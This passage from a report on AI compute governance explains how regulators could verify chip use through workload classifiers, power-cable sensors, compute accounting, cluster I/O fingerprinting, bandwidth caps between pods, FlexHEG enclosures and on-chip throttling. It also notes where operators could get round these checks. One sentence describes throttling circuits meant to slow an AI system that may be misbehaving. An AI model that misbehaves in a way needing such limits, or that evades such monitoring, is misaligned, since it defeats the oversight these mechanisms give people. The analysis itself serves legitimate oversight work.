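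Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm is reported to a regulator. The classifier is more useful for deciding which jobs to examine. In the example, somebody would have to check 50 jobs instead of 1,000 and would still find nearly all the training. Most training is legal, so it makes sense to start with the customers who have used enough chip-hours for a large run.

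### Measuring from outside the chip

A sensor on the power cable avoids the need to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of the current, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested with models it had not learned from.

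The probe took ten million measurements a second, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one in 256. Cheaper sensors might therefore be enough. Someone would still have to install them, protect them and probably keep watch at the site.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November, used the same kind of probe differently. The operator first declares what the chip will do, and the inspector records the current while the chip does that work. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling the recordings, so it doesn't need any examples of forbidden work.

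In Kimpson's test, the declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The monitor then tracked a chip that kept switching between declared inference and spells of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188 complete training spells, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be a problem in a large data centre, because 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the rate, however, and Kimpson's experiment used only one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models that companies serve.

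Mistakes in setting up such a monitor can be hard to notice. It needs two sets of recordings, one to learn what declared work looks like and one to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. When Kimpson left idling out of the first set but not the second, the monitor missed all 188 periods of training, yet it seemed to work well because it raised no false alarms. Running some known training exposed the fault, because the monitor flagged less than 1% of it, compared with all of it when the recordings were complete.

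*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines what a monitor can learn when neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. The monitor would give the chip test computations and measure how long they take and how quickly the chip's memory responds, which would give some indication of what else the chip is doing.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the operator has to show that permitted work used so much of its chips' time that too little was left for a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describe similar versions:

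1. The operator declares all its chips and every job they run, including the code, data and results.
2. The verifier measures the total chip-hours separately, for example with electricity meters on the servers.
3. The verifier picks some of the declared jobs at random and re-runs parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. For training, it starts from one checkpoint and tests whether the declared code and data lead to the next. For inference, it gives the declared model some of the same prompts and compares the answers.
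4. The verifier calculates how many chip-hours the confirmed jobs should have taken and subtracts them from the total.
5. The operator passes if the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run.

How much chip time can go unexplained depends on the size of the site and the length of the period. With chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The table assumes the operator can explain 90% of its chips' time.

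| Site | Period | Total chip-hours | Unexplained chip-hours | Enough for 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 90 days | 21.6 million | 2.2 million | No |
| 10,000 chips | 1 year | 87.6 million | 8.8 million | Yes |
| 100,000 chips | 90 days | 216 million | 21.6 million | Yes, three times over |

The larger site's operator would have to account for about 97% of its time to rule out one such run in 90 days. Compute accounting is therefore most convincing when the forbidden run is large compared with the site.

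The fourth step is probably the hardest. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. In the earlier decode example, an H100 with 32 requests per batch ran at 11% of its peak speed. A verifier who assumed 40% would accept only about a quarter of the hours the job really took, so most of an honest operator's time would seem unexplained.

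The verifier could instead estimate the best utilisation anyone could achieve for each kind of job, and perhaps help slower operators to reach it. It could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but the relationship between the two depends on the number format, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

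The same program can give slightly different results each time it runs because of small rounding differences, so a verifier who re-runs a job has to know how much variation is normal. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove most of this variation from inference at low cost. Reinforcement learning is harder to check than ordinary training because the model produces its own training data as it trains, so the verifier can't use the safeguard of confirming that the data was in a random order.

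The verifier also needs access to the operator's code and model weights, which may be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. The trusted data centre would therefore release only the result of each check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order".

Compute accounting can also cover chips that are no longer used for AI. A verifier can re-run part of a physics simulation between two saved states, much as it would with AI training. Cryptocurrency mining is even easier to verify, because anyone can quickly check that a result meets the required condition.

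### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues treat compute accounting as one part of a larger system for checking compliance with agreements between countries. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
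| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and both sides must trust the computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in private | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
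| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own sources | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

The version of compute accounting described above belongs mainly to the analogue-sensor layer. Each layer has to check whether declarations are accurate, whether the declared work is allowed, and whether there is any undeclared work. Undeclared work includes work on chips that the operator never declared. Meters in known data centres can't find those chips, so the analogue-sensor layer also involves tracking chips from the factory to the end of their lives.

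Baker and colleagues list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods rather than as a layer, because it is too coarse to answer either question in full. A classifier may recognise training, but it can't tell whether the agreement allowed the run.

The three technical layers need more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until that research is done. The other three could start sooner. Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If AI systems take over more of the development work, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

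### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

A company gains little from a hidden training run if it can't get the finished model or the model's answers out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world.

A device on every outside connection would use a hash function to turn the data passing through it into short fingerprints. The auditor would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. The auditor could then ask for the data behind some of the fingerprints. The operator couldn't substitute other data, because the fingerprints would no longer match. A secure facility would then re-run the declared job to check that it produced those data.

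The auditor wouldn't need to check much of the traffic. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random would give the auditor a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were in total.

The two sides would not have to agree on a chip they both trusted. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that only fingerprints went to the auditor, and the auditor confirm that the fingerprints were unaltered. The device would also standardise the traffic's timing and technical labels so that they could not carry extra information.

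Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not yet tested a complete device. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The remaining weakness is that a model's answers vary slightly, which could let some information leak unnoticed. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs might leak a 1 TB model in less than three days. Making models give exactly repeatable answers would remove most of this weakness.

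The method also doesn't prevent hidden work inside the cluster or measure how much computation that work uses. Its value depends on data having no other way out of the building, so inspectors would also have to watch the site.

### When chips change jobs every day

DeepSeek serves users by day and frees some servers for training at night, which would be a reasonable test for any of these methods. A good method would allow this switch and still detect a forbidden training run.

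| Method | Does it work with frequent job changes? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Yes, but only as an upper limit on each customer's computation | Accurate hours |
| Workload classification | Yes | A few seconds of readings, and examples of similar work |
| Comparison with recordings of declared work | Only among jobs on a fixed list | A new recording for each new kind of job |
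| Compute accounting | Yes, with more record-keeping | An entry for every job and every gap between jobs |
| Traffic recording | Yes | Stored data and a way to re-run the jobs |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | No, because they fix a chip's role in advance | Control over the network |

Comparison with recordings suits a server that does the same few things for months. In another of Kimpson's tests, the recordings covered decode but not idling, and the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An operator that changed its models or software every week would need frequent visits from inspectors, or would set off more alarms than anyone could follow up.

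The time between jobs can matter as much for compute accounting as the jobs themselves. Suppose a site's 100,000 chips spend half an hour each evening and each morning switching jobs. This takes only 4% of the day, but over 90 days it adds up to 9 million chip-hours, more than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take. The operator would have to declare these gaps too, and the verifier could use power meters to confirm that the chips were doing little work during them.

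Some changes in a chip's use leave no physical trace. When a server switches from answering customers to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, the chip's readings could stay the same, even though EU rules probably count the new work as training. To tell the two uses apart, a regulator would have to find out where the outputs went. Network traffic records could help if the chips that update the weights are in another cluster. If they are in the same cluster, the regulator would need either the operator's job records, checked by re-running samples, or a staff member willing to explain.

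## Can hardware be held to one kind of use?

Regulators would have less need to monitor chip use if some chips could serve models but were impractical for large training runs. The most detailed proposal for this would slow the links between groups of chips, because large training runs send far more data over those links than text inference does.

### A speed limit between pods

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calculate how slow connections between groups of chips would affect serving and training a model. They imagine a data centre divided into pods of 128 H100s. The chips in a pod keep their fast links to each other, but each pod has only a very slow connection to everything else. A pod can then serve a large model on its own, but pods can't exchange data fast enough to train one together.

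Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. For most of its training, Meta used 128 H100s for each copy of the model. If each of these groups is a pod, training produces this much traffic:

- Each pod calculates 405 billion gradients, which take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each.
- It has to send them out and receive the average about every 6.2 seconds, the time it takes to process one batch.
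- This requires 810 / 6.2, or about 131 GB/s in each direction.

In inference, only tokens have to enter and leave the pod:

- The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one.
- In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs read about 5,000 tokens of prompts a second, so 128 would read about 40,000.
- This requires 40,000 × 17 / 8, or about 85,000 bytes a second (85 KB/s).

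Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. But developers can train with much less communication than Meta used, so Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction. They suggest an illustrative bandwidth cap between what training would need after that reduction and what inference needs.

| Traffic in one direction | Bandwidth | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
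| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | About 1 million |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s | 105 |
| Illustrative cap | 125 KB/s | 1 |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Writing answers | 17 KB/s | 0.1 |

Under this cap, even the leaner kind of training would take about 105 times as long, so a 60-day run would take about 17 years. Scher and Thiergart also consider splitting the model's layers among the pods, which would then exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. They estimate that, with 100-fold compression, 128 pods would process about 1,250 tokens a second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run.

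A pod could still train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 systems use GPUs that are about 2.5 times as fast, and 128 of those would take about two and a half years. The permitted pod size should therefore depend on the speed of the chips. The cap would restrict only large training runs, and fine-tuning would remain easy.

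Inspectors could verify the cap without seeing any code, data or weights. They would check the cables and networking equipment, then install cameras to show whether anyone changes them later. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden wireless link could carry far more data than the cap allows. They think all of this could be ready within two years, mostly using existing technology.

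### What the cap would cost

Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days, and even a model with 70 billion parameters would take 13 days. To solve this, Scher and Thiergart propose networking equipment with a physical switch that would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, the larger model would load in about 16 seconds.

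A pod could use the same 16 seconds to exchange a full set of gradients. One exchange every two days is far less often than in the lower-communication training that Scher and Thiergart consider, which has one about every ten minutes. But an agreement would have to limit how often the fast connection opened and for how long.

Images and video are harder to accommodate. Sending a one-megabyte image would use a pod's whole outgoing connection for eight seconds, and a pod normally serves many users at once. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this. Some pods could handle images under closer supervision while the rest handled only text. Or the cap could apply only to outgoing data, so that models could receive images but reply only in text.

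The cap would also need frequent revision. H20s tuned for DeepSeek-V4-Pro each generated 703 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, a pod of 128 would send out 191 KB/s, which is already over the cap.

The gap between training and inference is narrower for small models, which process tokens faster. On an H100 at peak speed, a 30-billion-parameter model could read about 16,500 tokens a second, which comes to 4.5 MB/s for the whole pod. A cap that allowed this would slow the leaner training of Llama only about threefold. Operators could use smaller pods for small models, or compress the tokens. Scher and Thiergart expect compression to less than one bit per token, which would cut the 4.5 MB/s to about 264 KB/s.

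A more serious weakness is that some training consists mostly of inference. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, generating the attempts took 93% of the chip-hours. Capped pods could do all of this, because they would only have to send out text. The developer would need only a much smaller uncapped cluster to update the weights, which it could send to the pods whenever the fast connection opened. Scher and Thiergart accept that their limits might do little to slow such training.

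Operators would also lose some flexibility. DeepSeek's daily cycle freed 18% of its servers' time for research and training. Capped servers could use those hours for small experiments or less urgent inference, but not for a large training run. Scientific users might lose more, since large simulations often exchange data between many chips at every step. Ansari finds no published analysis of a limit that would prevent frontier training without restricting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation covers only inference, so a site that also ran simulations would probably need an exemption.

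### Fixed sets of chips

A manufacturer could instead build the limit into the chips. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND for a "fixed set", a group of chips allowed to communicate at high speed with each other but only slowly with chips outside the set. No existing chip enforces such a limit.

The limit would stay with the chips if their owner sold them, and it would depend less on cameras, but it would complicate repairs. At the rate H100s are replaced in the Delta computing system, a set of 128 would need about one new chip a year, and somebody would have to authorise each one to join the set.

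The speed limit matters as much as how the chips enforce it. Ansari mentions a version, based on a question the US Bureau of Industry and Security put to the public, that limits communication outside the pod to 1 GB/s. If that limit applied to a whole pod of 128 chips, it would make Meta's training method about 130 times slower but wouldn't slow the leaner method. If it applied to each chip, the pod could send 128 GB/s, almost as much as Meta's method needed.

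*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech) proposes extending export controls on less secure chips, which would give manufacturers a reason to add features such as fixed sets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed sets with chip registries, licences and production limits in a plan for halting large training runs worldwide.

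Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and limits on outside equipment as achievable in the near term. Ansari also quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who warn that the limits' "long-term utility is increasingly questionable" because training across slow connections is improving quickly. That objection is stronger against a limit built into hardware, because a regulator could not lower it later.

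### Chips that are deliberately poor at training

Chip designers usually have no reason to make an inference chip bad at training. Google's TPU 8i, for example, has 80% of the arithmetic speed of its training counterpart. Scher and Thiergart propose research into chips that nobody could practically use for training, but warn that making them may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible".

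Limiting a chip's arithmetic speed would not be enough on its own to prevent large training runs. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak speed, yet 100,000 H20s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days if the links between them were fast enough. Reducing the speed further would also slow prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt, so users would wait longer for the first word of a reply.

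A more promising option is a chip that leaves out operations training needs, such as the backward pass. Scher and Thiergart think a capable government could probably get around the restriction, but that it could work for domestic regulation, where companies are more likely to obey the law and employees can report violations. They expect such a chip to take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to produce in large numbers.

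The owner of a chip designed for one kind of inference might be unable to fine-tune models on it, and the chip's resale value would depend on continued demand for that kind of inference. The chip could still generate synthetic data and the attempts at tasks used in reinforcement learning.

### Rules that can change

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would let the rules for a chip change during its life. An early proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), sets two main requirements. Nobody should be able to get around the rules without permanently disabling the chip, and rule-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware.

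Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how this could work:

1. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler processor.
2. All data and instructions pass through the second processor on their way in or out, so it can check them against the rules.
3. The second processors on different chips exchange signed records, which allows them to add up the computation in a large training run.
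4. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The rules could allow inference but stop training above a set number of FLOP, or limit how many chips work together. Such rules suit hardware that changes jobs better than fixed sets do, because the same chips could serve users all year and train for one approved month. The second processor would also provide much better evidence than a sensor on a power cable, but it couldn't detect whether a developer later trained on the answers it let through.

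Someone has to control the updates. In one version, the second processor would block the AI chip unless it received new firmware, the chip's built-in software, about every three months. Whoever issued the firmware could then disable every chip by withholding updates. Ansari expects many governments to find that power unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could control the rules together. Their possible rules also include guarantees that some kinds of work could never later be forbidden.

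Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, though early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to become widespread. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much speed a chip would lose by sending all its data through a second processor. Repairs would probably cost more, since a technician couldn't replace one faulty part without opening the enclosure.

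### Slowing a chip on command

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that could slow an AI system while it runs. They are meant to limit a system that may be misbehaving without shutting down everything else on the chip. The four proposed controls all restrict the chip's access to the small, fast memories that feed its arithmetic units.

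They tested the controls on a simulated A100 running typical inference calculations. The table shows how much each control slowed the calculations at its strongest setting, which cuts a resource to one-eighth or makes a delay eight times as long.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache (fast memory that all the cores use) | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay before the cache replies | 3% | 80% |
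| Less bandwidth from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% |

The first control is the most relevant to limiting training. Training resembles prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow both and leave decode almost unchanged, though Ma and Forzani didn't test training. Even if training slowed by 80%, an operator could make up the loss with five times as many chips. Slower prefill would also make users wait longer for the chip to process their prompts.

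Ma and Forzani tried the controls on six other programs, including simulations and graphics, and most slowed down much less than the AI work. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. The new circuits would be tiny. Three of the controls would need about 5,000 to 11,000 one-bit storage elements each, and the fourth would need none. But nobody has built them into a real chip, and the design doesn't specify who would decide to slow a chip or how they would know it was necessary.

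The methods differ in whether they work on existing chips and in how a site could return to training:

| Method | Could it be added to chips in use? | What would let the site train again? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow links between pods | Yes | Changing a switch or cable |
| Fixed sets | No | Authorising a larger set, if the design allows it |
| Chips that are poor at training | No | Buying different chips |
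| FlexHEG | Perhaps, by enclosing existing servers | Changing the rules |
| Ma and Forzani's controls | No | Sending an authorised signal |

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold graphics cards that it deliberately slowed for one kind of work. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for its cards. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that software for the new RTX 3060 would detect signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. Nvidia also introduced separate mining cards, using chips that did not meet its standards for gaming.

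The limit applied only to new cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Nvidia later extended it to other models. But it also accidentally released a version of its software without the full limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, and had to withdraw that version.

Nvidia removed the limit in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped relying on GPU mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* notes that GPU mining was by then unprofitable for other reasons. It is hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers because of the limit, since cryptocurrency prices and chip supply were also changing.

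Limiting AI training would be harder than limiting Ethereum mining. Mining used one known algorithm, whereas training shares most of its operations with inference and developers keep changing how they do it. Halving a miner's income from a card may be enough to make the card a bad purchase, but a government that badly wanted a frontier model could make up for a similar limit by buying twice as many chips. Nvidia also chose its limit for commercial reasons and could drop it when those reasons disappeared. A limit on training would need a law or agreement to keep it in place.

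### Chips already in service

New features leave older chips unrestricted. Suppose the installed base starts at 100 chips and grows by 50% a year, every new chip has the feature, and old chips stay in service:

| Years after introduction | All chips | Chips without the feature | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| 3 | 338 | 100 | 30% |
| 5 | 759 | 100 | 13% |

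After five years, chips without the feature are a small share of the total, but their number hasn't fallen. The world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. Just 0.5% of that, or 100,000 H100s, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days if the chips were in one cluster. Some old chips would fail or be scrapped, but cloud companies have kept several designs in service for seven to ten years. If growth in computing power slowed to 20% a year, chips without the feature would still make up 40% of the total after five years.

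The longer restrictions are delayed, the more unrestricted chips there will be. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. At 50% annual growth, the stock of unrestricted chips would rise from the equivalent of 20 million H100s to 37 million in 18 months, or to 101 million in four years. Four years after either date, those chips would still make up 20% of the total.

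#### Adding limits to old chips

Slow links between pods are the most practical way to limit old chips, because they need only new networking equipment and regular inspection. But dividing 20 million H100s into groups of 128 would make about 156,000 pods, each needing a slow connection, shielding and a camera. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

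Secure enclosures would allow more detailed rules than a licence in the chip's firmware, but would be more expensive to add. Ansari describes a RAND proposal for such a licence, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal speed when the licence expires. A firmware update could probably add a simple version to H100s, which already check that their firmware is genuine, but someone with physical access might be able to defeat it. The licence would limit when a chip could run, but not what it was used for.

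Regulators could exempt small groups of old chips to reduce their own workload. But operators could link many small sites and use them together. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. An exemption would be safer if it limited each site's connections to other data centres.

### Converting a site back to training

An operator may have good reasons to train on hardware that has been serving users, for example if demand falls or governments decide that a particular training run is safe. With Scher and Thiergart's equipment, this would only require changing the switches. They see that as an advantage if circumstances change, but also as a risk, because it would make it easy for a government to abandon an agreement, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal.

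Operators could convert hardware to another use before inspectors noticed. A large cluster can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a few days, so a run of that size might finish between monthly inspections. Cameras and seals would have to report a change immediately, and other governments would need a plan for responding within days.

An agreement would therefore have to settle several points before anyone converted a site:

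- **What counts as conversion.** Raising the speed limit, joining two pods or changing the firmware could each make training possible. Opening the fast connection briefly to load a model should be a separate case, with its own time limit.
- **Who can approve it.** Ansari describes proposals for several governments to sign each large training run cryptographically before it can start. Nobody has built a prototype, and the proposals don't settle what happens if one government fails to reply.
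- **What the approval covers.** It could name the chips, the maximum number of FLOP and the end date. While the links were fast, the operator would have to account for its chip-hours.
- **How the site returns to inference.** Inspectors would need to confirm that the links were slow again and that the operator had not kept a second set of fast equipment.
- **What happens if a government withdraws.** The parties could store the fast networking equipment in another country, so that conversion would take weeks. Approved training would then take just as long to start.

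The agreement would also have to cover chips that leave the site. Unlike a fixed set or secure enclosure, a slow network doesn't move with the chips. If the owner sold 10,000 H100s from a capped data centre, the buyer could connect them with ordinary fast links. To prevent this, the agreement could require the buyer to install the same limits, and inspectors to check them, before the chips were switched on.
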